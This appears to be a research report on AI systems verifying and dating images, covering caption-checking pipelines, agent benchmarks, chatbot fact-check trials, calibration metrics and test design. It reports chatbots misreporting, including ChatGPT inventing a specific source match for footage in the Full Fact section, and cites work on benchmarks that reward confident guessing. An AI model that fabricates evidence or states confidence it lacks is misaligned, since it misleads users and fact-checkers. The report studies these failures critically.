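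AI-generated material is growing quickly, though. The European Digital Media Observatory, which collects figures from fact-checkers across Europe, found that it featured in 252 of 1,605 fact-checks in one month, a record 16% (EDMO, 2026). That is lower than ImageWhisperer's 37% partly because EDMO's total includes claims made only in text.

### How COVE checks a caption

To check a caption, a system has to find out where the picture really comes from and compare the two. COVE, the system that Tonglet and colleagues published in 2025, does this in four stages:

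1. *Gather evidence.* COVE runs a reverse image search and collects the captions of matching pictures. It also looks for Wikipedia entries that match people, products or landmarks in the picture, and a vision-language model describes the scene, the people and any objects it detects.
2. *Predict the true context.* A language model, Meta's Llama 3, uses the evidence to answer a question about each of seven items: the picture's source, date, location, motivation, people, things and event. It answers "Unknown" if the evidence doesn't contain the answer.
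3. *Fill the gaps.* If the date is missing but the location and at least one of the people, event or motivation are known, Llama 3 writes up to three questions that could help to date the picture. The system looks for answers in Wikipedia, and the model tries again. It does the same for a missing location.
4. *Judge the caption.* The model compares the caption with the predicted context, lists any inconsistencies and decides whether the caption is accurate or out of context.

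Suppose the evidence for the Amish photograph names the parade and the state but not the year. In the third stage, the model could look up the parade's date on Wikipedia. If the date was there, the model would fill in 2020, and a caption dating the picture to 2024 would then fail in the fourth stage.

COVE accepts or rejects some captions before it predicts any context. It accepts a caption if it matches, word for word, one already attached to a copy of the picture, or if a web search for the caption returns the same picture. It rejects a caption that turns up attached to a clearly different picture. These rules work well when the original is on a newspaper's website, but a false caption that many sites had copied word for word would pass. Such errors seem to be rare, since they caused none of the mistakes in a sample of 200 real cases.

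The model may also answer "Unknown, probably accurate" or "Unknown, probably out of context", and the researchers count these as ordinary verdicts. They replace a plain "Unknown" with whichever verdict the model gives more often. In the results below, COVE therefore gives a verdict on every picture, even when it has found almost nothing about it.

### Artificial mismatches and real cases

Researchers have mostly tested such systems on NewsCLIPpings, which pairs news photographs with captions taken from other, similar photographs. Tonglet and colleagues also used the 624 fact-checked pictures in 5Pils-OOC. Each picture appears once with its false caption and once with a true one, which GPT-4 wrote from the fact-checkers' findings. Guessing would score 50% on either test.

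| System | NewsCLIPpings accuracy | 5Pils-OOC accuracy | True captions accepted (5Pils-OOC) | False captions rejected (5Pils-OOC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AITR | 93.5% | 52.6% | 81.4% | 23.9% |
| RED-DOT | 90.3% | 46.8% | 42.8% | 50.8% |
| SNIFFER | 88.4% | 56.3% | 86.4% | 26.1% |
| COVE with DeBERTa, a small trained model | 87.9% | 56.7% | 47.6% | 65.9% |
| COVE with Llama 3 | 86.7% | 58.2% | 33.0% | 83.3% |
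| Llama 3 given the true context | 95.1% | 95.9% | 99.7% | 92.1% |

Systems that were right about 90% of the time on artificial mismatches between images and captions did little better than guessing on real cases. AITR, which has the highest score on the artificial mismatches in NewsCLIPpings, missed three-quarters of the false captions in real cases.

On the real cases, AITR and RED-DOT used a learned shortcut and rejected the caption whenever the image search had found any captions for the picture, whatever those captions were about. They would therefore reject a true caption with good evidence online.

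COVE with Llama 3 was the most accurate on real cases. It rejected 83.3% of the false captions but also two-thirds of the true ones, so its lead is smaller than the first figure suggests. As with misdating pictures as old or new, a system that ignores the evidence has two error rates that add up to 100%, here the share of false captions it accepts and the share of true captions it rejects. They add up to 84% for COVE with Llama 3 and 88% for SNIFFER. Most of the difference between the two systems is that COVE rejects more captions, whether true or false.

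The real cases are harder for several reasons. The pictures in NewsCLIPpings are good quality, come from news articles and mostly show Western settings. Most of those in 5Pils-OOC are from East Africa and South Asia, and the pages about them include text in Amharic, Arabic, Hindi and Telugu. In *Out-of-Context Misinformation Detection via Variational Domain-Invariant Learning with Test-Time Training*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a more general problem in which detectors tend to do poorly on kinds of news missing from their training data.

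The way researchers build a test can also make it too easy. *MultiCaption* (2026) criticises an earlier dataset because many captions labelled as out of context contain denials or other wording typical of fact-checks, which a program could spot without looking at the picture. *NepOOC-M* (2026) introduces a test in Nepali and English and found that the text alone often gave away the answer, largely because of how the test was built. NewsCLIPpings prevents this by using every caption twice, once with the right picture and once with a wrong one.

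### Finding the context is the hard part

When the researchers gave Llama 3 the true context instead of COVE's prediction, its accuracy on true captions rose from 58.2% to 95.9%. The higher figure overstates how well the model would do in practice, because GPT-4 had written those captions from the same context, so Llama 3 was almost certain to find them consistent. Its 92.1% success rate in rejecting false captions is a fairer measure, since those came from real posts.

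An analysis of COVE's errors supports the same conclusion. In a sample of real cases, wrong context items caused 57% of the errors, missing items caused 37%, and bad reasoning from a correct context caused only about 1%. Many of the wrong items came from irrelevant Wikipedia entries, which the system often matched to scenes from Africa and South Asia. A missing date contributed to 26% of the errors.

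Dates were among the hardest items to recover. COVE's date score averaged 41.5 out of 100 on NewsCLIPpings but only 7.0 on 5Pils-OOC, where it would have been 3.3 without the gap-filling stage.

This score is low partly because the researchers gave COVE only the titles of the matching pages for the real cases, without their publication dates, to compare it fairly with the other systems. Those dates could have set a latest possible date for many of the pictures. But they would probably not have solved the problem, because the group's 2024 system could use them and still usually got the year wrong. All these systems use models from 2024 or earlier, so current models might recover more dates.

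Knowing a picture's true context also helps people, because the same picture can be reused with a new false caption. Tonglet and colleagues asked six students to judge 90 new captions for 30 pictures, after telling them that an earlier caption for each picture had been false. Accuracy rose from 34% to 86% for the three students who then saw the context COVE had predicted, and from 39% to 60% for the three who saw SNIFFER's explanations of what was wrong with the old caption. An explanation that a caption names the wrong place doesn't help with a later caption that gives the wrong date. The study was very small, and it used only pictures whose earlier false caption the system had correctly detected.

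### Judging a picture without a caption

People often send a chatbot a picture and ask only whether it is real. With no caption to compare with the evidence, the system has to choose what to check. *EviScene* (October 2026) describes an agent that receives a picture and a general instruction to verify it, and must decide whether the facts support or refute the situation shown.

The agent works in a loop of up to 24 actions. At each step, it writes a short piece of reasoning, picks a tool and uses the result to choose what to do next. It can zoom in on part of the picture, read text, search the web, run a reverse image search, open a page or compare the picture with one found online. In one example, the agent had to work out whether a museum had opened or was still under construction. Evidence about the right building was not enough, because it could have been about the wrong stage of the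 project.

The researchers tested the agent on 1,527 pictures, with fact-checking websites blocked. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on supported and refuted pictures. They also measured the Strict Evidence Sufficiency Rate, the share of answers that gave both the right verdict and enough evidence for it.

| Model | Balanced accuracy, picture only | Balanced accuracy, as agent | Evidence sufficiency, picture only | Evidence sufficiency, as agent |
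|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 78.1% | 3.7% | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.6% | 81.6% | 9.1% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.6% | 62.4% | 5.6% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.7% | 72.3% | 1.7% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained for the task | not reported | 79.1% | not reported | 52.3% |

Searching made the verdicts slightly more accurate and greatly improved the evidence for them. Without searching, GPT-5.5 judged 74% of the pictures correctly, but about 19 out of 20 of those correct verdicts came without enough evidence, so a user could not tell them from its mistakes. Even for the trained agent, about a third of the correct verdicts lacked enough evidence.

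Access to evidence through search barely reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's bias toward rejecting pictures. Without search, it rejected 97% of the refuted pictures but accepted only 29% of the supported ones. With search, it accepted 30% of the supported ones.

Removing web search reduced the trained agent's evidence sufficiency from 52% to 36%, and removing image search instead reduced it to 40%.

Gemini 3.7 Flash both graded the answers and helped select examples for the last stage of the agent's training, which might have favoured the agent. The effect can't be large, because the agent scored 50.5% before that stage.

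The test covers twelve kinds of factual error, so it doesn't directly measure how well models date pictures. Many of the pictures are also AI-generated, including some that show real events accurately. An authentic photograph with no caption or visible text contains few claims that could be false. If someone sends the Amish photograph on its own, the agent may correctly find that the parade took place, but the user won't learn whether it happened in 2020 or 2024 unless the answer includes the date.

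### Dating errors in Full Fact's trial

Full Fact's 2026 trial tested public chatbots on the kind of pictures and claims that people ask about. Based on Full Fact's published descriptions, 17 of the 39 entries in its list of major errors involve chatbots accepting a fake or edited picture as real. Another 13 involve real footage that chatbots misidentified, usually by giving the wrong place, event or date.

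Some of these errors made old footage look new, as with the September 2025 march in London and the fire in Saudi Arabia. A video of a recent fire near Glasgow Central Station led to the opposite error. ChatGPT wrongly replied that it matched footage of a residential fire in Tel Aviv, and named the street, the date (26 October 2024) and the Israeli news outlet that had supposedly posted it first. Gemini 2.5 Pro also dated the video to October 2024, while Grok answered that it showed an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. Details like ChatGPT's may make a wrong answer look like the result of a successful image search.

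Gemini 3.1 Pro misidentified footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated. The footage was real but was circulating with a false caption. A user who believed the model would have been right to distrust the post, but for the wrong reason, and might then have dismissed the same footage in an accurate report about the 2020 fire. The model repeated the answer after Full Fact had published its article.

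Six of the 39 entries come from this second round of questions. Five are errors that persisted, and one is new. Grok corrected a false quotation that it had attributed to Zohran Mamdani, but then denied that he was mayor of New York. Grok-4's training data end in November 2024, a year before his election, which may explain the error.

Google's complaint about out-of-date models is reasonable for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out in February 2026, appears in nine of the 39 entries. The better results that Google reported from the Gemini website are harder to assess, because Google retested the claims only after Full Fact contacted it, when the fact-checks could already have been online. OpenAI's objection about links to posts could explain some of the errors, including ChatGPT's answer about Glasgow. It wouldn't excuse the made-up match, because a model can produce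 a reply stating that it can't open a video.

We can't tell whether the error rate is high or low without the total number of questions. The first round produced 33 entries. If reporters had asked about 50 claims, at least one chatbot would have made a major error on about two-thirds of them, but if they had asked about 500, it would have been about one in fifteen.

### The graves in Minab

After the strike on the girls' school in Minab, an aerial photograph of rows of newly dug graves circulated worldwide. On 3 March 2026, Supriya Shrinate, a spokesperson for India's Congress party, posted it with a message about the victims. The lawyer Shashank Shekhar Jha replied that the photograph showed Indonesia during the Covid-19 pandemic. His reply had more than 600,000 views by the time Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, examined it. The next day he made the same claim about another picture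 of the graves.

The photograph was authentic and one day old when Shrinate posted it. Alt News established this in three steps:

1. A reverse image search led to a post by Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, dated 2 March.
2. Reuters had published the picture on the same day, with a caption about graves for the victims in Minab.
3. The Iranian embassy in India had posted four pictures of the same burial site. The fact-checkers compared one of them with an image on Google Maps and identified the place as Minab's cemetery.

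The third step is the strongest evidence against Jha's claim because it rules out Indonesia. It doesn't establish the date by itself, since someone could have photographed the cemetery earlier. Alt News relied on the Reuters caption and the other pictures of the burials to date the picture. Reuters credited it to an Iranian source, so the date depends partly on Iran's account, though nobody has produced an earlier copy.

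Gemini and Grok reportedly made the same kind of mistake as Jha, according to the AI Incident Database's *Minab Hermud Cemetery*. Alt News doesn't report where Jha got the idea of Indonesia, so it is unclear whether a chatbot was involved.

Full Fact investigated another image of the burials, which didn't match the ones Iranian state media had released. Siwei Lyu, an expert in digital forensics at the University at Buffalo, concluded that it was AI-generated, and the account that posted the earliest known copy had described it that way. Grok, which reportedly rejected a real photograph of the graves, accepted a fake picture of an Iranian children's funeral as real in Full Fact's trial, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro.

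An AI detector could have helped with the fake, but not with the claim about Indonesia. It would have found no sign of AI in the real photograph, whether or not it was from Indonesia.

Fakes can also make people more suspicious of authentic pictures. Five days into the war, people were already wrongly flagging real images as false, according to the European Broadcasting Union's article *AI on the frontlines*. Shayan Sardarizadeh, a journalist at BBC Verify, thought the war might already have broken the record for AI-generated videos and images. If most striking pictures of a war are fake, some suspicion is reasonable, but the number of fakes is no reason to think that a particular picture is an old one from Indonesia.

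### One video, 312 replies

A chatbot may also give different answers to people who ask about the same picture. DFRLab, a research group that studies online disinformation, measured this in *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (June 2025). It collected about 130,000 posts that Grok wrote between 12 and 15 June 2025 about that earlier war. Nearly half dealt with misinformation or checking claims.

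One AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, supposedly Ben Gurion in Tel Aviv, had more than 6.8 million views. Users asked Grok about it 353 times and got 312 replies. Before X displayed a community note (a correction that users write and rate) under the post, 31% of the replies confirmed that the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. Another 3% confirmed the damage but placed it at a different airport. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the claim within the same minute.

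If each reply independently had a 34% chance of confirming the damage, two people asking about the video would get conflicting answers 45% of the time (2 × 0.34 × 0.66). This helps explain how users on both sides of an argument can produce screenshots of Grok agreeing with them. It is also a reason to be careful with trials that ask a chatbot each question only once.

The video was fake, but some of Grok's errors were like those made with authentic pictures that have false dates. In several replies it attributed the damage to a real missile attack on the airport on 4 May, more than a month earlier. It also gave the text in the video as "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", when the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. Grok treated another AI-generated video, of collapsing buildings, as real and cited accurate news reports about Iranian strikes as evidence. Reports of an event don't show that a particular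 video is from that event, whether the video is AI-generated or old footage with a new caption.

Grok began citing the community note within about a minute of its appearance and used it 67 times to call the video inauthentic. Some replies still treated the video as real. Grok did better with a claim that nobody could confirm. DFRLab examined more than 170 replies about a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel, and in all of them Grok said it couldn't verify the claim.

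### Whether chatbots teach people to spot false captions

People could rely less on such answers if using a chatbot taught them to check pictures themselves. Jaidka and colleagues tested whether it does with about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore, using out-of-context pictures such as the Amish parade. They randomly assigned participants to see unrelated news (the control group), get links to sources, read a written fact-check, or talk to a chatbot.

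The chatbot guided people through five steps: comparing the picture with the caption, comparing the caption with other evidence, checking the source, weighing the surrounding evidence and summing up. It asked a question at each step and gave its verdict only at the end. The researchers took the procedure from SNIFFER, citing its 88.4% accuracy on NewsCLIPpings, but used a newer language model for the conversation. SNIFFER's poor results on 5Pils-OOC matter less here, because all three groups that received help also got the original caption and a link to the source.

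Participants rated how true and how fake each item seemed on scales from 1 to 5, and the researchers combined the ratings into an accuracy score. Right after the conversation, the chatbot group scored 0.097 standard deviations higher than the control group, which is a small effect. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the chatbot group did better than about 54% of the control group. The links and the written fact-check had no clear effect on accuracy. All three kinds of help made people slightly less willing to share false claims, and the links had about as much effect as the chatbot.

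A week later, the researchers tested 2,142 people again without any help. None of the three groups had kept an advantage. Compared with the control group, the chatbot group's score had fallen by 0.10 points on the five-point scale, while the other two had barely changed.

That fall is only weak evidence that the chatbot did harm, since a difference of this size could easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.09). The results varied by country. In India, the chatbot group declined about as much on new claims as on repeated ones. In Singapore, the decline appeared only on repeated claims, and in the United States all three groups improved on repeated claims. The finding that nobody learned a lasting skill is better supported, but it applies to a single conversation with a scripted chatbot between October 2024 and February 2025. Some participants complained that the chatbot was slow or repetitive.

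These results are compatible with the large improvement among the students who saw COVE's output. Those students judged new captions for pictures whose true context they had just been shown, whereas people in the second test of the three-country experiment had to judge claims on their own. Jaidka and colleagues recommend that chatbots show users the source, the original caption and the reverse image search results, and leave more of the checking to them over several conversations. They have not yet tested whether this produces a lasting skill.

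## Testing whether a model's confidence about dates is justified

People who can't check a picture themselves often go by how sure a chatbot sounds, so its confidence should be a good guide to whether it is right. A model can express its confidence in a date as a probability for each possible year or month, or as a range. If the model is calibrated, its 80% ranges should contain the true date about 80% of the time.

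A model can be calibrated and still be useless. Suppose half the pictures in a test are from 2018 and half are from 2025. A model that gives every picture a 50% chance of being from each year is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't show which pictures are older. A score should reward a model for narrowing down the date as well as for calibration.

### Scoring a set of probabilities

The log score depends only on the probability that the model gave to the true date:

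log score = −ln *p*(true date).

The logarithmic score is the negative natural log of the probability the model gave to the true date, and lower is better. A probability of 50% scores 0.69 and 10% scores 2.30. A model that gave the true date 0% scores infinity. The score doesn't depend on how close the model's other guesses were to the true date. If the true year is 2025 and the model gave it 10%, the score is 2.30 whether the other 90% was on 2024 or 1950.

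The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) takes distance into account. For whole years it is

CRPS = Σ (*F*(*y*) − *H*(*y*))²,

added up over all years *y*. *F*(*y*) is the probability the model gives to the picture being from year *y* or earlier. *H*(*y*) is 0 for years before the true one and 1 from the true year onwards.

Grok dated the photograph of Mariam Dawwas to 2018, but it was taken in 2025. For the answer "certainly 2018", *F* is 1 from 2018 onwards, but *H* stays at 0 until 2025. Each of the seven years from 2018 to 2024 adds 1, so the CRPS is 7. For "half 2018, half 2025", *F* is 0.5 in those seven years. Each year adds 0.5², or 0.25, so the CRPS is 1.75.

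| Answer (the truth is 2025) | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly 2018 | infinite | 7 |
| 70% 2018, 30% 2025 | 1.20 | 3.43 |
| Half 2018, half 2025 | 0.69 | 1.75 |
| Certainly 2024 | infinite | 1 |
| Certainly 2025 | 0 | 0 |

Both scores are proper, which means that a model gets the best score on average by reporting what it believes. Suppose a model believes there is a 70% chance that the picture is from 2018 and a 30% chance that it is from 2025. If it reports a probability of *q* for 2018, its expected CRPS is

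7 × [0.7 × (1 − *q*)² + 0.3 × *q*²].

This is 2.1 if the model states 100% confidence and 1.75 if it states 50%. The lowest possible value is 1.47, at *q* = 0.7, so overstating or understating confidence makes the expected score worse.

### Scoring ranges

A model can build a range from quantiles. Its 90% quantile, for example, is the year by which it thinks there is a 90% chance that someone had taken the picture. The pinball loss scores a quantile *q* at level *τ* against the true year *y*:

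loss = max( *τ* × (*y* − *q*), (*τ* − 1) × (*y* − *q*) ).

If the truth is 2025, a 90% quantile of 2023 has a loss of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and one of 2027 has a loss of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. A 90% quantile should be too early only one time in ten, so the loss penalizes an early quantile nine times as heavily as one that is late by the same amount. Averaging the loss over all levels from 0 to 1 and doubling it gives the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

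Coverage is the share of ranges that contain the truth. It means little without the width of the ranges, because "between 1826 and today" covers almost every photograph. The Winkler score combines the two:

Winkler score = width + (2/*α*) × (distance from the range to the truth, if outside it),

where *α* is the share of ranges that should miss, or 0.2 for 80% ranges. If the truth is 2025, the range 2015–2019 scores 4 + 10 × 6 = 64, while 2015–2026 scores 11.

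Schneider and Bell (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Art-Historical Dating with Vision–Language Models*, applied these measures to artworks made between 1401 and 2000. They trained small programs to predict quantiles from image embeddings. They then measured how far the true dates of 600 other artworks fell outside the predicted ranges, and widened all the ranges to compensate. These are the results for the 80% ranges on a further 600 artworks:

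| Method | Coverage | Average width | Winkler score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same range for every artwork | 82.5% | 448 years | 514 |
| CLIP embeddings, before widening | 63.7% | 178 years | 330 |
| CLIP embeddings, after widening | 80.5% | 235 years | 309 |

Coverage alone would favour the method that ignores the picture.

Good overall coverage can also hide errors at the ends of a timeline. With another model, SigLIP2, the widened ranges covered 82% of all the artworks but only 73% of those from the twentieth century, which the model dated 69 years too early on average. It dated fifteenth-century works too late, so its estimates were skewed towards the middle of the collection's date range. New photographs are always at the end of the timeline, so the same tendency would lead a model to date them too early. A test should therefore report coverage for the newest items separately.

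### Why exact-hit scoring encourages guessing

Many tests give one point for the exact date and none for anything else. Suppose a model assigns a picture a 10% chance of coming from each year from 2016 to 2025. Guessing one of those years scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" and "2016 to 2025" score nothing, so guessing is always the better strategy. A guess also gets the same score whether the model gives its confidence as 10% or 100%, so these tests don't penalize overconfidence.

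In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep making confident errors partly because most evaluations reward guessing and developers optimise models to do well on them. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though the birthday is in autumn. They recommend changing how popular benchmarks grade uncertainty, because adding a few tests for false statements would do little while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

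### The metrics used for images

Researchers mostly grade image dates in three ways, and all of them grade a single answer. Exact match counts correct dates. The year-distance score, which Tonglet and colleagues introduced in 2024 and later used to test COVE, is

score = 1 / (1 + *d*),

where *d* is the error in years. Grok's 2018 answer would get 0.125, whether Grok had called it certain or a wild guess.

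This score also favours models that always answer. When Tonglet and colleagues gave models only the text of matching web pages, GPT-4 found the exact date slightly more often than Llama 2 (7.6% against 6.1%). But its year-distance score was far lower (23.7% against 37.7%) because it often declined to answer, which scores zero.

The average is also hard to interpret, because models with very different reliability can get almost the same score. The researchers took their best result, 39.4%, to mean a typical error of a year and a half. But a model could score about the same by being exactly right 39% of the time and decades off the rest of the time.

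GREAT, a metric that Siingh, Rawat and colleagues (2025) introduced in *GETReason*, scores the century, decade, year, month and day separately. The century has to match exactly. Each other unit scores

max(0, 1 − error / *T*),

where *T* is 50 years for the decade, 5 years for the year, 6 months for the month and 15 days for the day. The date score is a weighted average, with weights of 1 for the century and decade, 1.25 for the year, and 1.5 each for the month and day.

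Scoring the units separately leads to odd results. Suppose the true date is 1 January 2025:

| Answer | Century | Decade | Year | Month | Day | Date score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 (one day off) | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 1 January 2015 (ten years off) | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.77 |

The metric can also give a misleadingly high score to a model that ignores the picture. Tonglet and colleagues used GREAT to test NewsRECON on New York Times photographs from 2010 to 2021. If the true dates were evenly distributed over those years, always answering "15 June 2015" would score about 64%. The best system in their comparison scored 61.3%. The real dates aren't perfectly evenly distributed, so the comparison is rough, but a GREAT score of around 60% is weak evidence that a model can date pictures.

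Other tests have the same limitation. Tekaya and colleagues reported the average error in years, and *Beyond Memorization* also counted answers within five years of the truth. GTPred, which Li and colleagues built from a guessing game, accepts ranges and scores how much they overlap with the correct range. But models don't have to say how likely their range is to be right, so the test can't measure calibration.

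### Measured confidence about dates

Zhou and colleagues provide some of the little direct evidence on photographs. They asked one model, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B, for the year of 1,028 photographs and for its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Exact year | Within one year | Within three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70–79 | 140 | 17% | 29% | 51% |
| 80–89 | 251 | 25% | 40% | 63% |
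| 90–94 | 281 | 33% | 48% | 69% |
| 95–99 | 354 | 58% | 70% | 82% |

The other two answers had a confidence of 60–69, and both were wrong. Zhou and colleagues point out that the scores are informative, since more confident answers were right more often. But the scores are much too high. The model's average confidence was about 88%, while it got the exact year only 37% of the time. Even if an answer within three years counts as correct, it was right only 69% of the time.

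The sample probably makes the model look better than it would in ordinary use, because it excludes pictures without useful clues, about which a calibrated model should be least confident. The model was slightly more confident about photographs from 2022 to 2025 (91% on average) than about those from 2002 to 2011 (87%). The study doesn't report accuracy by period, so it's unclear whether that extra confidence was justified.

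Models are also overconfident when they give ranges for other kinds of numbers. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested models on estimation questions, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The models' 99% ranges contained the right answer only about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level hardly helped. GPT-4o-mini's 90%, 95% and 99% ranges contained the right answer 63%, 59% and 64% of the time. These were small, inexpensive models, and larger ones may do better.

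Models can also be underconfident. In the test by Qian and colleagues, GPT-5 denied knowing many financial facts that it could pick out correctly.

Research on stated confidence often leaves out questions whose answers change. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) says it doesn't cover such claims. *Shared Doubt* (2026) filters out questions such as who is prime minister of Japan, because the stored answers may now be wrong. Leaving these questions out makes grading easier, but a model that is well calibrated in these studies may not be well calibrated on questions about current events.

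### From probabilities to a verdict

Someone who asks whether a picture is current needs a verdict rather than a list of years. If *w* is the age limit and *t* is today's date, the probability that the picture is current is

*p* = sum of P(*c*) over all capture dates *c* with *t* − *c* < *w*.

Suppose someone asks on 5 December 2026 whether a photograph is less than 30 days old. The model gives a 45% chance (*p*) that it is from the past 30 days, 20% that it is from earlier in 2026 and 35% that it is older. If the model had given only years, it would have put 65% on 2026, and spreading that evenly over the year so far would leave just 6% for the past 30 days. The model therefore has to give dates that are at least as precise as the age limit.

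The right verdict also depends on the cost of each error. Let *A* be the cost of misdating an old picture as new and *B* the cost of misdating a new picture as old. If the model has to choose, it should answer "current" when

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *B*).

With equal costs, the threshold is 50%. If the model may also decline, at a cost of *D*, it should answer "old" only when *p* × *B* is below *D*, and "current" only when (1 − *p*) × *A* is below *D*. The costs in this table are invented:

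| User | Cost of misdating as new | Cost of misdating as old | Cost of no verdict | "Old" if *p* is below | "Current" if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News editor choosing a picture to publish | 9 | 1 | 0.3 | 30% | 97% |
| Investigator collecting evidence of attacks | 1 | 3 | 0.3 | 10% | 70% |

For the photograph above, the model should give neither user a verdict. At 20%, it should tell the editor that the picture is old but still give the investigator no verdict, so that the investigator doesn't discard a picture that may be recent.

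These thresholds work only if the probabilities are calibrated. When Qwen3-VL-8B gave a year with at least 95% confidence, the year was right 58% of the time, so an editor who trusted those confidence scores would publish many old pictures as new.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is well suited to testing a model's confidence about whether a picture is current, because it covers every possible cut-off year. Each term in its sum is the squared error of the model's probability that the picture is from year *y* or earlier. A test with one age limit can use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the model's probability *p* that the picture is current and the outcome (1 if it is current, 0 if not).

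### Designing a sound test

A sound test could start with 400 pictures from the past month and 400 old ones that people reposted as new that month. The two groups should show similar subjects, so that a model can't do well by assuming every flood picture is old. Testers should report the error rate for each group separately. With 400 pictures per group, an error rate of 10% has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, compared with six for 100 pictures.

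Testing with equal numbers of old and new pictures makes the error rates easy to compare, but it can distort the measure of calibration. If only 20% of the pictures people normally ask about are old, a model calibrated for those pictures will give too high a probability that the test pictures are new. The testers can tell the model about the equal split, or weight the results to match the usual mix. To reduce the share of old pictures from 50% to 20%, they would count each old picture as 0.4 and each new one as 1.6.

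The test should also vary the current date given in the prompt. A photograph from 20 November 2026 is less than 30 days old on 5 December 2026 but not a year later, so the model's verdict should change with the date. Ahmed and colleagues used the same idea when they tested one document on two dates. A third version of the prompt should omit the date, as some developer tools do. If the model can search the web, testers should give it saved search results when the date is invented, because live pages would contradict that date.

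Testers can check whether a model's confidence follows the evidence by running every item twice, once with search on and once with it off. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) uses the term "evidence-state calibration" to mean that a model's confidence matches its chance of being right with the evidence it has, and changes when new evidence changes that chance. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time without search and 80% with it. If it always states 60% confidence, it looks perfectly calibrated when testers combine the results, but its confidence is off by 20 points in both conditions.

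Retrieval doesn't always help either. When Zhou and colleagues gave models text from Wikipedia and Wikimedia, the share of years that Qwen3-VL-8B got exactly right rose from 35.8% to 37.0%, but MiniCPM-V-4.5's share fell from 31.5% to 29.6%.

Testers can allow for abstention by giving 1 point for a correct verdict, 0 for declining to answer and −*k*/(1 − *k*) for an error, where *k* is the confidence they want a model to have before it answers. If *k* is 75%, an error loses 3 points. A model that answers every question and is right 70% of the time then averages −0.2 points, while one that answers 60% of the questions and gets 90% of those right averages 0.36. The testers should also publish the share of questions answered, because a model that always declined would score 0 and beat the first model.

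### Benchmarks that go out of date

Tests of current knowledge also go out of date. In *When Benchmarks Age* (2025), Jiang, Chang and colleagues checked the time-sensitive questions in five popular benchmarks from 2017 to 2023. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the stored answers no longer matched what they found online. One benchmark still gave China as the most populous country, although India had overtaken it.

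Models lose marks for current answers when the answer key is out of date. On 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the benchmark, GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer but got no credit. These figures are approximate because the current answers came from an automatic search, and only about 90% of its results were accurate in a manual check.

Giving a model old text makes the problem worse. Each question in BoolQ, one of the five benchmarks, comes with a passage. Qwen2.5-7B's answers matched current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than they matched the answer key when the passage was left out, but matched the answer key 12.2 points more often when it was included.

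A photograph's capture date doesn't change, so an image benchmark ages differently. Its pictures stop being new, and until someone replaces them, a model can get every item right by answering "old". Later models may also have seen the pictures in training. In a test run in December 2026, the new pictures should date from July 2026 or later, because the latest Claude models have a cutoff of June 2026. The testers should keep the pictures' true dates private until the test ends and then replace the items. When search is on, they should also block pages that reveal the answer, such as fact-checks published after the question was asked.

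A model may still have memorized the old pictures in a test after the new ones are replaced. Including obscure and previously unpublished old pictures would help show whether it can also date pictures that weren't in its training data.

### What existing tests leave out

None of the following tests asks whether an item is current, and each lacks several other parts of the design:

| Test | Changes the current date | With and without search | Measure of confidence | Newest items |
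|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Seeing Time* (Zhou and colleagues) | No | Small retrieval test | Score from 0 to 100, for one model | 2025 |
| GTPred (Li and colleagues) | No | Without only | None | March 2025 at the latest |
| NewsRECON's tests (Tonglet and colleagues) | No | With and without news articles | None | 2021 and 2023 |
| FinDendro (Qian and colleagues) | Yes | Without only | Claims to know or to be guessing | September 2026 |
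| Artwork dating (Schneider and Bell) | No | Without only | 80% ranges | 2000 |

FinDendro is the most up to date, but it tests financial facts rather than pictures. The artwork study measures confidence best, but its newest items are 26 years old.

Full Fact's trial is closer to how people use chatbots, and the claims it tested were always new. If Full Fact also asked the chatbots for probabilities, published the number of questions and added enough authentic recent pictures, the trial would provide much of the missing evidence about whether chatbots are right as often as their confidence suggests.

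## Training models to be uncertain about dates

Qwen3-VL-8B was far too confident when dating photographs, and ChatGPT flatly denied that Maduro had been captured. Training might correct both problems. What a model learns depends on the examples the developer chooses and how training scores the model's answers.

### Predicting a range

Schneider and Bell trained their artwork-dating system to produce ranges. They took 6,000 artworks from Wikidata, an open database, with 500 from each half-century between 1401 and 2000 and equal numbers of paintings, prints, drawings and sculptures. Their method, quantile regression, works like this:

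1. Turn each picture into an embedding with an existing image model, such as CLIP. The image model is "frozen", meaning that training doesn't change it.
2. Compress the embedding to 128 numbers.
3. Use the midpoint of the catalogue date as the correct answer, so "1620–1630" becomes 1625.
4. Train three separate predictors with the pinball loss, for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles. The middle one gives the best guess and the other two give the ends of an 80% range.
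5. Widen the ranges by the amount needed to contain 80% of the dates of 600 artworks held back from training.

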